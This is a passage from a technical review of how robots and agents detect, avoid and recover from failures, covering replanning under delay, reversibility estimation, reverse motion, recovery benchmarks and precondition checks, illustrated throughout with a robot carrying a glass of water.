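Here *v*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the policy's own direction and *v*ₒₗₔ leads back to the old chunk. *W* starts close to 1 if the risk score barely exceeds the threshold, so the new motions resemble the old ones, and close to 0 if the score exceeds it by a lot. *W* also shrinks for later actions. The first three actions always stay fixed, and if the computation overruns, the system discards any further actions whose time has passed.

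Liu and colleagues compared several ways of responding to an alarm. They disturbed 1,080 simulated executions, for example by pushing an object or the robot's base, and in each one tried every response from the same moment with the same random numbers. At the normal delay of 0.3 seconds, a single repair by CheckVLA's rule rescued 16.9% of the executions that would otherwise have failed and harmed 2.8% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Real-time chunking rescued 13.7% and harmed 4.1%. Generating a new chunk freely and cutting off its outdated beginning rescued 10.1% and harmed 8.9%.

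They then varied the delay and let the system make further repairs. The table shows the share of disturbed executions that succeeded.

| Response to the alarm | No delay | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA's rule | 55.8% | 53.2% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 31.4% |
| Real-time chunking | 53.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 39.7% | 29.1% |
| New chunk, outdated part cut off | 48.9% | 46.0% | 39.8% | 33.2% | 23.4% |
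| Waiting for the old chunk to end | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |

With a one-second delay, even the best rule does worse than ignoring the alarm until the chunk ends. A longer delay leaves fewer actions to change, and the new motions respond to an older image, which is probably why they can do more harm than good. The comparison may slightly favor waiting, because Liu and colleagues assume that a slower policy does not affect how well waiting works. Still, a robot with a slow policy should not replan at every alarm.

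### Results in simulated kitchens

On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated kitchens, CheckVLA succeeded in 36.1% of attempts. A version that replanned at regular intervals succeeded in 27.6%, with almost as many policy calls (10.1 per attempt, compared with 10.2 for CheckVLA). Better timing accounted for only 3.9 percentage points of the 8.5-point difference. Varying how much of the old chunk to keep added another 2.6, and a memory of earlier images added 2.0.

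The memory addresses the risk that a policy replanning from only the current image will lose track of what the robot has already done. The robot undid and did not restore an average of 1.34 completed subgoals per attempt without the memory, compared with 0.18 with it.

CheckVLA and replanning at regular intervals both took 1.18 times as long as executing each chunk without checks. Running the monitor without acting on its alarms took 1.06 times as long, so most of CheckVLA's extra time came from the additional policy calls.

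The 77.9% rate of timely detection includes only alarms raised after the deviation becomes visible and before the recovery window closes. A person marks when the deviation becomes visible in each execution. Liu and colleagues use the outcomes of the tested repairs to find when the window closes, which is the earliest time after which none of the tested repair rules can restore success.

Timely detection is much more common than rescue. One likely reason is that the window stays open as long as any tested rule could still work, whereas the rescue rate measures one rule and allows only one repair. Heavy disturbances are easy to notice, and the monitor detected them in time more often than light ones (82% versus 71%). But only 42% of the heavily disturbed executions were recoverable, compared with 90% of the lightly disturbed ones.

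In a sample of 140 failures that remained despite CheckVLA, annotators attributed 31.4% to a missed or late alarm. In another 23.6%, the situation had become physically unrecoverable before the new motions could start. Faster detection would help with some of these failures, but not with the 14.3% in which the policy itself produced the wrong motions or misunderstood the task.

The 5% guarantee covers only the first unnecessary alarm in an execution that would have succeeded and that resembles the calibration data. It doesn't limit missed failures or unnecessary alarms after a repair, and it doesn't ensure that the repaired motion is safe. The guarantee may also fail under new conditions. Briefly blocking part of the camera's view raised the rate of unnecessary first alarms to 7.4%. A robot carrying a glass of water could satisfy the guarantee and still spill the water whenever it replans.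 Liu and colleagues say that their simulations do not establish safety on physical robots.

### When options expire during planning

CheckVLA rewrites a few seconds of motion, but sometimes the robot needs different steps. For example, someone may put a laptop on the only free spot on the table while the robot is carrying the glass there. The planner then has to search for another place, and some alternatives may disappear before it finishes.

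*Temporal Planning while the Clock Ticks* (Cashmore, Coles and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that accounts for its own computing time. It builds plans one action at a time and works out the latest time each action can start. The earliest of these limits is the latest time the robot can begin the plan. Once that time has passed, the planner discards the plan.

The planner can also discard plans that it probably won't finish in time. It estimates the remaining search time as

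*R* = Δ*e* × *n*/*r*

where *n* is the estimated number of missing actions and *r* is the number of partial plans the planner can expand per second. Δ*e* is the average number of other partial plans it expands before it returns to a given one. If a plan lacks five actions, Δ*e* is 20 and *r* is 100, the search will take about another second. The planner therefore drops this plan if the robot would have to begin it within 0.8 seconds.

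*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) studies how a planner should divide its time between competing plans. In its example, every plan that involves a ten o'clock bus becomes useless at ten, so the planner should consider such plans only if it can complete one before then. Dividing time equally can be the worst choice. If two plans each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six, working on them equally means that neither will be ready. Finding the best division is computationally intractable in general, so the paper uses a rule that favours plans with early deadlines and a high chance of success relative to the computing time they need.

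### Starting before the plan is complete

These methods require a complete plan before the robot acts. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, drop this requirement and let the planner keep working while the first action is under way. They illustrate the benefit with a traveller who has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes and can take a train or a taxi:

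- The train leaves in six minutes and takes 22. The planner needs eight minutes to work out the rest of the route, and there is a 20% chance that it involves a ten-minute bus ride, which would make the traveller late.
- The taxi takes 22 minutes, including the call. Paying takes one minute or ten, with equal probability, and only the shorter time is acceptable. The planner needs either four or eight minutes to find out which it is, again with equal probability.

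If the traveller needs a complete plan before acting, they can't take the train, because it leaves before the plan is ready. The taxi works only if the planner finishes in four minutes and payment takes one, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the traveller may act before the plan is complete, the planner should spend four minutes planning the taxi trip. If this produces a workable plan, the traveller takes the taxi. Otherwise the traveller boards the train and the planner works out the rest during the ride. This raises the chance of success to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

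Boarding the train is effectively irreversible, since there is no time to go back for a taxi, but it is still the right choice because by then waiting for a complete plan would certainly fail. Starting before the plan is complete makes most sense when time is this short, when the planner can keep working during the action, and when the action fits most of the plans that could still succeed.

When waiting might work, the case for acting now is weaker if the first action is irreversible. Suppose the action leads to success with probability *a*. If it turns out to be wrong, the robot can undo it in time and succeed another way with probability *u*. Acting now then succeeds with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*. With *a* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5, this is 0.8, which is better than waiting if waiting succeeds with probability 0.7. If the robot cannot undo the action, *u* is 0 and the chance of success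 is only 0.6, so the robot should wait. Even a reversible action can use up the time that another plan needs, which lowers *u*.

The estimates behind such a comparison can also be wrong, especially early in the search. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* that a bad choice of what to search next wastes only a little computing time, whereas starting the wrong action often ruins the plan. Their planner therefore starts an action early only if this raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set threshold and it has already expanded at least ten partial plans that begin with that action.

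Coles and colleagues tested the planner on simulated logistics problems with one to three robots. When the simulated processor was slow, starting early solved considerably more problems than waiting for a complete plan, but the advantage shrank on faster processors. When they reduced the required minimum from ten partial plans to one, waiting for a complete plan did better on the faster processors. This supports the idea that a planner should gather more evidence before an irreversible action. However, the simulated actions always worked as planned, and Coles and colleagues say their method is still far from running on real robots.

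The theory also treats all failures alike, because it maximises the probability of reaching the goal on time. This suits the traveller, for whom every failure means missing the flight. But a robot that waits too long may only deliver the water late, while one that starts the wrong action may drop the glass. The robot should therefore be more reluctant to take irreversible steps than the theory implies. If the free spot on the table disappears, the robot can slow down and return towards the counter while the planner looks for another spot, because both actions are easy to reverse. It should not let go of the glass until the planner has found a place to put it.

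## Estimating whether an action can be undone

A robot can take more care with irreversible steps only if it can identify them. Software developers can partly settle this in advance by labelling each tool, as Waghmare and Sufi did. Fixed labels suit a robot less well, because whether a command can be undone depends on the situation. If a robot opens its gripper while the glass it holds is standing on a table, it can pick the glass up again, but not if it opens the gripper over the floor and the glass breaks. The robot therefore needs to estimate reversibility for each combination of action and situation.

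### What counts as going back

The reversibility of an action *a* in a state *s* is the best achievable probability of getting back within *K* steps:

ρ(*s*, *a*) = max over π of Pr(the robot reaches *G*(*s*) within *K* steps after *a* by following π)

Here π is any policy the robot could follow, and *G*(*s*) is the set of states that count as a return to *s*. Reversibility differs from recoverability. A robot that has spilled a third of the water can still deliver the rest, so the task is recoverable even though the spill is irreversible.

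The choice of *K* affects which outcomes count as irreversible. If *K* corresponds to one minute, a puddle that takes the robot two minutes to mop up does. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also defines a version without a cut-off, in which a return after *N* steps counts as γᴺ, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a guaranteed return after 10 steps counts as 0.90 and one after 100 steps as 0.37.

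The choice of *G*(*s*) matters more. The strictest option is to accept only the identical state. This works in a simulated grid, but in a kitchen it would make nearly every action irreversible, since a glass never returns to exactly the same spot. The alternative is to accept any state that is equally good for the purpose, such as one where an identical cup has replaced the broken one. The 2018 paper covers both options with a similarity score, e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the new state and the old one. An identical state scores 1 and a very different one scores close to 0. If δ is infinite for any difference, only the identical state counts.

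A poorly chosen δ can hide real damage. A distance based on camera images might be larger for a moving shadow than for a hairline crack. If the distance only checks for an intact cup, replacing a broken heirloom with a tumbler would count as undoing the damage. The robot could also break one tumbler after another, and each replacement would count as a full recovery until no cups were left.

The maximum over policies is the hardest part to estimate, because no robot can try every way of going back. Most estimators measure how often one policy gets back. Apart from random error, that rate can't exceed the maximum, so these estimators tend to mistake reversible actions for irreversible ones.

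### Learning a policy that goes back

Roboticists had built reversibility models by 2007, on the principle that a robot should avoid actions it can't undo. These models estimated how reversible each action was in a given state. Later methods train neural networks to make such estimates.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, a forward policy that learns the task and a reset policy that learns to restore the starting conditions. Before the robot takes an action proposed by the forward policy, the program checks *Q*(*s*, *a*), the reset policy's expected reward if the robot takes that action. If the value is below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, *Q* is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed.

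This is close to the definition above, except that the robot has to get back to the start of the task rather than the state just before the action. The estimate also improves with practice. As the reset policy learns to return from more places, the robot may explore more of them.

The method reduced the need for human help in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without making training take longer. A robot arm learned to push a puck somewhat more slowly than with a manual reset after every attempt, but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended up with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

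Early in training, the reset policy can still miss a dangerous state, and its estimates are unreliable in states the robot hasn't visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several value networks from different random starting points. A designer can stop the robot when any network gives a low value or, less cautiously, only when all of them do. The robot can't prove that it is stuck, so the program labels a state irreversible after the reset policy has failed a set number of times, and then requests a manual reset. A cup out of the robot's reach under the sofa would meet this test, even if a longer arm could reach it.

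If a water-serving robot's reward for resetting requires only an upright glass on the counter, the robot can spill the water and still earn the full reward with an empty glass. A more serious problem arises when the task is meant to have an irreversible result. In one of the grid worlds, the robot could finish at either of two goals, and the reset policy kept it away from the one it couldn't leave. That was the right choice because the other goal was just as good. But nobody can put water back in the glass after the person at the table has drunk it, so a strict reset policy might stop the robot from serving it at all.

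*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility estimate for a different decision, when to call a person. Its system, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and asks for help when the robot seems to be in one. This limits the time the robot wastes on hopeless attempts, but the call comes too late to prevent the irreversible outcome, such as a broken glass.

### Learning from the order of events

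Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, points out that judging whether an action is reversible takes a working knowledge of physics. He and his colleagues developed a method that estimates reversibility from experience instead. Going from one situation to another is probably reversible if the two follow each other in either order about equally often, and probably irreversible if one always comes first.

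Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, give the formula for this measure, which is called precedence. For a state *s* and a later state *s*′, it is

ψ(*s*′, *s*) = (expected number of pairs in which *s*′ comes after *s*) / (expected number of pairs in either order)

The count includes only pairs within a fixed time window. An action's score is the average of ψ(*s*′, *s*) over the states *s*′ that the action can lead to. A score near 0.5 suggests that the action is reversible, and a score near 1 suggests that it is irreversible.

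Suppose the robot's recordings contain 40 pairs of moments in which the glass is on the counter in one and in the gripper in the other. The gripper moment comes second in 21 of them, so the score for picking up the glass is 21/40, or about 0.53. The recordings also contain 12 pairs with a full glass in one moment and a puddle on the floor in the other. The puddle comes second in all 12, so the score for tipping the glass is 1.

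A robot with cameras almost never gets the same image twice, so it can't simply count how often one observation comes before another. Instead, a neural network learns to predict which of two observations came first. The recordings already contain the order, so nobody has to label them.

The main weakness is that the order shows what usually happens, while reversibility depends on what could happen. Suppose the robot often opens a cupboard but never closes it, because none of its tasks require that. The open door always comes after the closed door, so opening it scores 1, the same as spilling the water. A robot that refuses actions with high scores would refuse to open the cupboard. Sorstkins and colleagues warn that such errors are likely when a robot behaves nearly the same way every time or rarely returns to earlier states.

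The opposite error, scoring an action as reversible when the robot can't undo it, is also possible and more dangerous. If a person regularly mops up and refills the glass within the time window, the recordings will show a puddle before a full glass about as often as after one. The score for a spill then falls towards 0.5, even though the robot can't mop. Designers would have to remove the changes people made from such recordings before using them.

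Sorstkins and colleagues add that a fixed window misses slow reversals, and that a single threshold rarely suits every situation. A robot may need a strict threshold near the edge of a table and a lenient one in the middle of an empty floor.

### Counting the options an action removes

A measure of reversibility concerns only the way back to one state. Once the robot has broken a glass, it can't get back, and breaking a second one makes no difference to the score. Relative reachability, the measure that *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proposes, instead penalises the robot for every state that has become harder to reach:

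penalty = (1/*n*) × sum over all *n* states *x* of max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*R*(*s*; *x*) measures how well the robot can reach *x* from its actual state *s*, and *b* is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing in this step. The maximum prevents new options from making up for lost ones.

For example, a kitchen with two glasses, each intact or broken, has four possible states. The robot can break a glass but not mend it. With both glasses intact, it can reach all four states. After it breaks the first glass, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking the second leaves only one reachable state and adds 1/4 = 0.25. Each break adds to the penalty, so the robot always has a reason not to break another glass.

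Comparing an outcome with what would happen if the robot did nothing also avoids penalising the robot for changes it didn't cause. If the person at the table drinks the water, the full glass is gone for good, but the robot has no reason to stop them because it would have been gone anyway.

A real kitchen has too many states to compute the measure exactly, so the robot would have to estimate the sum from a sample or a simplified description. The formula also weights all states equally, so losing the use of an heirloom adds no more to the penalty than losing the use of a jam jar, unless somebody adds weights. Designers also need to decide how much a lost option is worth relative to the reward for the task.

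### Estimating compared with undoing

Sorstkins and colleagues tested how much an estimate of reversibility helps a learning program compared with the ability to undo a bad move. Their estimator works on simple counts. When the program takes an action, it notes the current state and a deadline *K* steps later. If it is back in that state by the deadline, the result *y* is 1, and otherwise 0. The estimate for that state and action then moves slightly towards the result:

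Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + α*y*

Here α is small, 0.01 in the main comparison. The program uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. Actions with a low Φ receive a penalty. If a move turns out much worse than expected, a rollback returns the program to the state before the move.

The tests used two small simulated worlds. In one, the program crosses a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff and loses 100 points for each fall. In the other, it drives a taxi around a 5 × 5 grid and loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. The table shows averages over 100,000 episodes.

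| Version | Falls | Rollbacks (cliff) | Illegal taxi moves | Rollbacks (taxi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 2.21 | – | 110.2 | – |
| Reversibility estimate only | 2.38 | – | 111.8 | – |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 110.3 |
| Full method | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 111.5 |

The estimate alone made results slightly worse. Rollback alone raised the total reward by 56% in the cliff world and 67% in the taxi world, a little more than the full method did. In the taxi world, the penalty for a low Φ seems to have discouraged harmless moves that the program needed. The program did best in the cliff world when the starting value of Φ treated untried actions as irreversible, but in the taxi world it did best when that value treated them as reversible.

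The rollback counts suggest that the program didn't learn to avoid bad moves. Plain Q-learning made 110 illegal taxi moves per episode, and the version with rollback alone undid 110 moves. The reported rewards also add up only if undone moves carried no penalty. With the usual 10-point penalty for each of its 111.5 taxi rollbacks, the full method would have totaled about −1,682, slightly worse than plain Q-learning's −1,653.

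This is fair in a simulator, where an undone move leaves no trace, but a robot would have to physically drop the glass and then undo the drop. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to restore the previous state, which can be hard to provide in real systems.

### Moving the arm back

The nearest physical equivalent of a rollback is to run the robot's motion in reverse. This is easiest with factory robots. *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014) describes a programming language whose move instruction checks the sensors for signs of an error. Its developers planned to make recovery autonomous through reverse execution. A later programming model lets an assembly program run in reverse, so the robot takes apart what it has just assembled until the error is gone, then resumes assembly.

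Reverse execution can restore the parts as well as the arm if the robot is still holding them. If it pushed a peg into a hole, pulling back takes the peg out. But some steps need a different action to reverse them, and others, such as gluing, can't be reversed. *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) uses reversal for learning, because disturbing a tidy scene is often much easier than tidying it. The robot starts from the tidy scene, disturbs it at random, and plays the recording backwards to learn which scenes lead back to the tidy one. It can't learn the actions this way, because an action that changes one scene into another usually won't change it back.

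Two systems from 2026 apply reverse motion to VLAs. In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided each task into subtasks and trained the policy to output its progress through the current one. At about 90% progress, a separate language model uses the camera images to decide whether the robot should continue or return to an earlier subtask. To return, the robot replays its recorded motions in reverse. For the new attempt, the policy generates eight versions of the next action chunk, and the system picks the one that differs least from the others.

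*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small network that predicts failure from the policy's internal activity. When the predicted risk is high, the arm retraces its recent path and the policy takes over again. The system, Backtrack, records the arm's actual movement at each step rather than the movement the policy commanded. Otherwise, if the arm had pushed against the table without moving, it would later reverse a motion that never happened. The arm still returns only near its earlier position.

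The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, LIBERO-Long contains its longest tasks, and LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting and camera position.

| System and policy | Test | Without going back | With going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleVLA, OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| CycleVLA, π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| CycleVLA, OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-Plus | 65.2% | 72.6% |
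| CycleVLA, π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| CycleVLA, π0.5 | Real robot | 80% | 91% |
| Backtrack, SmolVLA | LIBERO-Long | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Backtrack, π0.5 | LIBERO-Long | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Backtrack, π0-FAST | LIBERO-Long | 85.3% | 92.4% |

CycleVLA's gains come only partly from going back. On LIBERO, the retrained OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 89.3% of attempts without any correction. Going back and choosing the next chunk at random raised this to 92.5%, and choosing it from eight versions raised it to 95.3%. The large gain with π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus may also come partly from the extra training on subtasks.

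The real-robot result is a difference of about five successes between 45 attempts with the system and 45 without it, on tasks such as hanging a teapot on a mug holder. In a separate test, people deliberately caused an error in every attempt, for example by moving a plate just as the robot was about to put an apple on it. CycleVLA corrected about 80% of these errors. None of the errors described involved anything breaking or spilling.

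Backtrack has been tested only in simulation, not on a physical robot. It cut the number of failures on LIBERO-Long by 19% to 48%, and extra time doesn't explain this, because the attempts without Backtrack had the same step limit. On the shorter tasks, where the policies already did well, the effect was small and sometimes slightly negative. Going back too readily can also do harm. One setting with a low alarm threshold and long retreats reduced π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long by 1.9 percentage points.

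Neither system restores the objects. The policy observes the scene again and continues from its current state, which is enough when the robot has missed a grasp or put a grape on the wrong plate. Ma and colleagues give the example of an object that drops on the way, after which the robot returns to the grasping subtask. That is a sensible plan for a can of corn, but if a glass of water fell and broke, the robot would return to the counter with nothing to grasp.

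Ma and colleagues say that their method assumes reversible transitions of the robot's state, which may not hold in highly dynamic or irreversible environments. The arm must at least be able to retrace its path, which it can't do if it is jammed or damaged, or if something has since blocked the way. For example, if a person at the table has leaned into the space the arm just left, reversing the recorded motion would move the arm into them.

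The assumption also excludes situations that continue to change while the arm moves back. Water that is already sloshing will keep sloshing when the gripper reverses. Even contact with a stationary object can be a problem, because the return motion can push objects further out of place, as Landeg and Tambe note. On LIBERO, retreating past the point of a grasp reopens the gripper. This is harmless if the glass is back on the counter, but the return is only approximate, so the robot might release the glass slightly above the counter.

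### Putting the scene right again

When moving the arm isn't enough, the robot has to restore the objects by handling them again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIBERO-Recover* on 2,178 situations from 130 simulated tasks. They ran six models and collected the failures. A language model graded each failure by how much the robot had to put right, and people checked a sample of the grades. The last column below is a simple average of the results for six policies on four groups of tasks. The glass examples are only illustrations.

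| Level | What recovery requires | With the glass of water | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeating the action | The gripper closed beside the glass | 33% |
| 2 | Adapting the action | The glass has shifted a few centimetres | 22% |
| 3 | Restoring the object first | An empty glass has tipped over | 14% |
| 4 | Removing an obstacle the robot created | The robot has knocked a box onto the free spot | 3% |

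Many of these policies complete over 90% of the same tasks when they start from the normal position. Individual results drop less regularly from one level to the next than the averages do. In 8 of the 24 comparisons, a policy did better at level 3 than at level 2. Level 4 was nearly always the hardest, and no policy ever succeeded at it on the largest group of tasks.

When Liu and colleagues gave the OpenVLA-OFT policy the first image of the task as a reference, its average success rose from 23.0% to 26.8%. This makes sense, because a robot can hardly restore a scene without knowing what it looked like. Training on demonstrations of recovery instead raised the average to 25.4%, but the policy did no better on the ordinary tasks, where it still had to notice its own mistakes.

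In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much a perfect undo would help. They collected 2,000 situations in which a simulated robot had gone off course, and tested several policies on 200 from each of two simulators. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts from the normal start but only 64.4% from these situations. When the simulator started it 30 steps earlier, with every object back in its earlier place, the rate rose to 74.0%. Using a monitor to decide when to go back raised it to 77.0%.

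No physical robot can undo 30 steps as completely as this rollback did, and about a quarter of attempts still failed with it. Going back may not help if the policy repeats the mistake or if the mistake began before the restored point. Li and colleagues also tried leaving the scene as it was and giving control to a specially trained policy for 30 steps. With the monitor, this succeeded in 75.5% of attempts, almost as many as the rollback, and a physical robot could do it too.

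Both benchmarks exclude failures that no policy could recover from, and RoboRecover also excludes situations that four reference policies almost always or almost never solved. Their success rates therefore apply only to mistakes that a robot can still correct. The rates would be lower in a kitchen where some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, cannot be undone.

RoboRecover also shows why a robot's own record is a poor guide to what is reversible. In the second simulator, RoboTwin, four policies recovered from only 15–20% of the situations that their own failures had produced. For each policy, the best of the other policies recovered from 58–70% of the same situations. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Li and colleagues picked the situations from runs in which the original policy had failed, but the gap is still large. A robot that cannot get a glass out from behind the toaster should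 check whether another controller could before treating the glass as lost.

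## Checking an action's preconditions before it starts

A robot cannot repair a glass it has dropped, but it can check that letting go is safe before it does so. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold for it to work safely, and its effects are the facts it changes. Setting down a full glass has at least five preconditions: the surface must be clear, level and within reach, the grip must be secure, and nobody's hand can be in the way. The effects are that the glass is on the table, the gripper is empty and the spot is taken.

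Planning programs have used preconditions and effects since STRIPS, a planner from 1971. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, apply them to a robot arm that handles transparent objects. In their notation, an action *a* on an object *o* is valid in the state *sₜ* if

PRE(*a*, *sₜ*, *o*, *E*) ⊆ *sₜ*

Before an action starts, every precondition must be among the facts that currently hold. *E* is fixed information about the surroundings, such as the position of a shelf. The next state is *sₜ*₊₁ = EFF(*a*, *sₜ*, *o*), so one action's effects can satisfy another's preconditions. For example, setting the glass down empties the gripper, and the robot needs an empty gripper to pick up anything else.

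The robot can look up some of these facts and has to sense others. It can learn a few only by touching or moving something.

| Precondition | How the robot can find out |
|---|---|
| The spot is within reach | Look up the table's position and the length of the arm |
| The spot is clear | Look at it with a camera |
| No hand is in the way | Keep looking while the arm moves |
| The surface is level and steady | Measure the slope with a depth camera, then press the glass down lightly |
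| The grip is secure | Lift the glass slightly and feel for slipping |

Touching works well as a test if the robot can still reverse the action. For example, a robot placing a glass on a table can lower it until the table carries the weight, then loosen its fingers without opening them. If the glass tilts, the fingers are still close enough to steady it.

A robot can discover some facts only by acting. In an example from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot has to put an apple on a plate that is inside a closed cabinet. It can't see that the plate is dirty until it opens the cabinet, so there is no particular reason for a plan written in advance to include wiping it. Even looking can require movement. In DeLTa, the camera is on the robot's hand, so the planner has a separate action for turning the hand to find an object.

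### Adding the missing step

Raman, Cohen and colleagues (*CAPE*, 2023) used failed preconditions to repair plans written by a language model. The model proposes skills from the robot's repertoire, and a separate program checks each skill's preconditions against the current state. If a precondition does not hold, the program writes a new prompt with the task, the steps so far and the error, and the model proposes a corrective step. For instance, when a four-legged robot had to prepare for a run, the program reported that it was sitting down, and the model proposed standing up.

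Earlier methods often retried the failed action or searched all available actions for one that would work. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, CAPE's plans scored 49.63% on a human-rated measure of correctness, compared with 28.89% for plans from SayCan, an earlier planner.

DeLTa relies more on an ordinary search program to repair plans. A language model that also reads images drafts a plan, and a translator rewrites it in a formal planning language. The search program then checks the actions that handle objects, updating the predicted state after each one. If a precondition fails, the program searches backward from the blocked action for steps that would make it possible, trying shorter sequences first.

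Suppose the plan tells a one-armed robot to pick up the glass while it is still holding a cloth. The search adds steps to put down the cloth and look for the glass first. If the search finds no suitable steps, the language model receives the unmet preconditions and the partial plan, and tries again. Lee and colleagues prefer the search where it works because repeated queries to the language model take time. They also found that the model's plan can stray from the task when the model tries to satisfy the robot's constraints.

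The search assumes that every action has exactly its expected effect, so DeLTa checks preconditions again during execution, against the actual state of the robot and its surroundings. The earlier the robot finds a problem, the less it has to undo. For example, a newspaper may be lying on the only spot where the glass could go. The robot can move the newspaper if it notices before picking up the glass, but if it arrives with the glass in its only gripper, it has to find somewhere else to put the glass first.

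### Scoring a motion without a list of conditions

A VLA usually outputs motions but does not output their preconditions, so Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, trained a network to judge the motions themselves. Its inputs are the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and a candidate chunk of five actions. It outputs the probability that the chunk is valid and a score for how much it should help.

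The training labels come from a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from a given situation. The basic score of a chunk is

*A* = *r* + γ⁵*HV*(after) − *V*(before)

*r* is the reward during the chunk, *V* is the critic's estimate, and γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. *H* is 0 if the chunk causes an irreversible failure such as a collision or a drop, and 1 otherwise. A chunk that brings the glass closer to the table but drops it gets no credit for the progress. Chunks that end within 20 steps before such a failure also lose points, because the mistake that causes a failure often happens earlier.

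The robot executes a chunk if its estimated probability of being valid is at least 0.275. Otherwise, the policy generates another chunk with different random noise. If five candidates fail, the robot executes the one whose second score is highest.

In simulation, this raised the average success rate of a policy called RynnVLA-002 on four groups of LIBERO tasks from 30.79% to 37.62%, with 10,000 attempts per group and method. Picking a candidate at random had no consistent benefit, so the improvement came from scoring the candidates and not from generating more of them. The original success rate was low, though, compared with other policies that complete over 90% of LIBERO tasks. Sun and colleagues also report gains with stronger policies, but those results come from case studies of individual tasks.

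On a separate test set, the network accepted 2% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. Because valid chunks are much more common, 28% of the chunks it rejected were valid.

Each check takes 183.9 milliseconds on average, but checking raises the time per decision from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. The robot considers about 1.5 candidates per decision, so the checks account for roughly 280 milliseconds of the increase. Generating new candidates accounts for most of the rest. A simulator can be paused while the robot decides, but in a physical setting a slipping glass could fall during the delay.

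A low score also doesn't show why the action was rejected. If the robot is holding a cloth and needs to pick up the glass, CAPE and DeLTa can identify the full gripper as the problem and add a step to put the cloth down. Sun and colleagues' method can only have the policy try a different motion, which won't help while the gripper is full.

### When to check and when to block

Two methods for language agents cover the timing and strictness of checks in more detail. Neither involves a physical robot. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. It runs a check when a goal becomes current, after an action fails, and after a relevant change in the state.

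At each check, the agent determines whether its current goal still serves the task and whether it can pursue that goal now. If the goal no longer serves the task, the agent drops it and returns to the goal below it on the stack. If the goal still makes sense but a prerequisite is missing, the agent puts that prerequisite on top of the stack. For example, an agent that had to settle a dinner bill through a payment app got an error because it had not logged in. After the check, the agent added logging in as a goal and completed the task.

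On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the full method raised success from 81–85% to 87–95%, depending on the language model. Removing the check lowered success for all three models, and for one of them success fell below that of an agent without a goal stack. The agent in the payment example discovered the missing login by trying and failing, which had almost no consequences, but a robot should find out whether its grip is loose before it lifts a full glass off the counter.

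Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, check every click, keystroke or command that could change something on a computer. A model that reads the screen answers yes if the action should run now and no otherwise. The program uses the probabilities behind the answer rather than the answer alone:

*p*ₙₒ = *P*(no) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

The check blocks the action if *p*ₙₒ is at least a threshold θ. Lowering θ blocks more correct actions but lets fewer bad ones through. To choose θ, Suh and colleagues first run the check on recorded tasks without enforcing it. They then take the lowest threshold that keeps wrong blocks within a chosen limit.

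Wrongly blocked actions are counted per task. If a check has an independent 1% chance of blocking each correct action, it interrupts about 18% of tasks with 20 actions. The table shows the results for two models with θ set to 0.78.

| Model | Correct runs with a wrong block | Bad actions wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% | 17 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 |

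With only 24 bad actions, the true rates of wrong passes could easily be 15 to 20 percentage points higher or lower. The median check took about 1.5 seconds.

Suh and colleagues consider a wrong block worse than a wrong pass, provided that separate safeguards protect irreversible actions such as payments. This ranking suits routine office work, but when a robot is about to open its gripper, a wrong pass can break a glass, while a wrong block usually causes a short wait. The robot could use a low threshold for blocking the gripper from opening and a higher one for blocking actions it can easily reverse.

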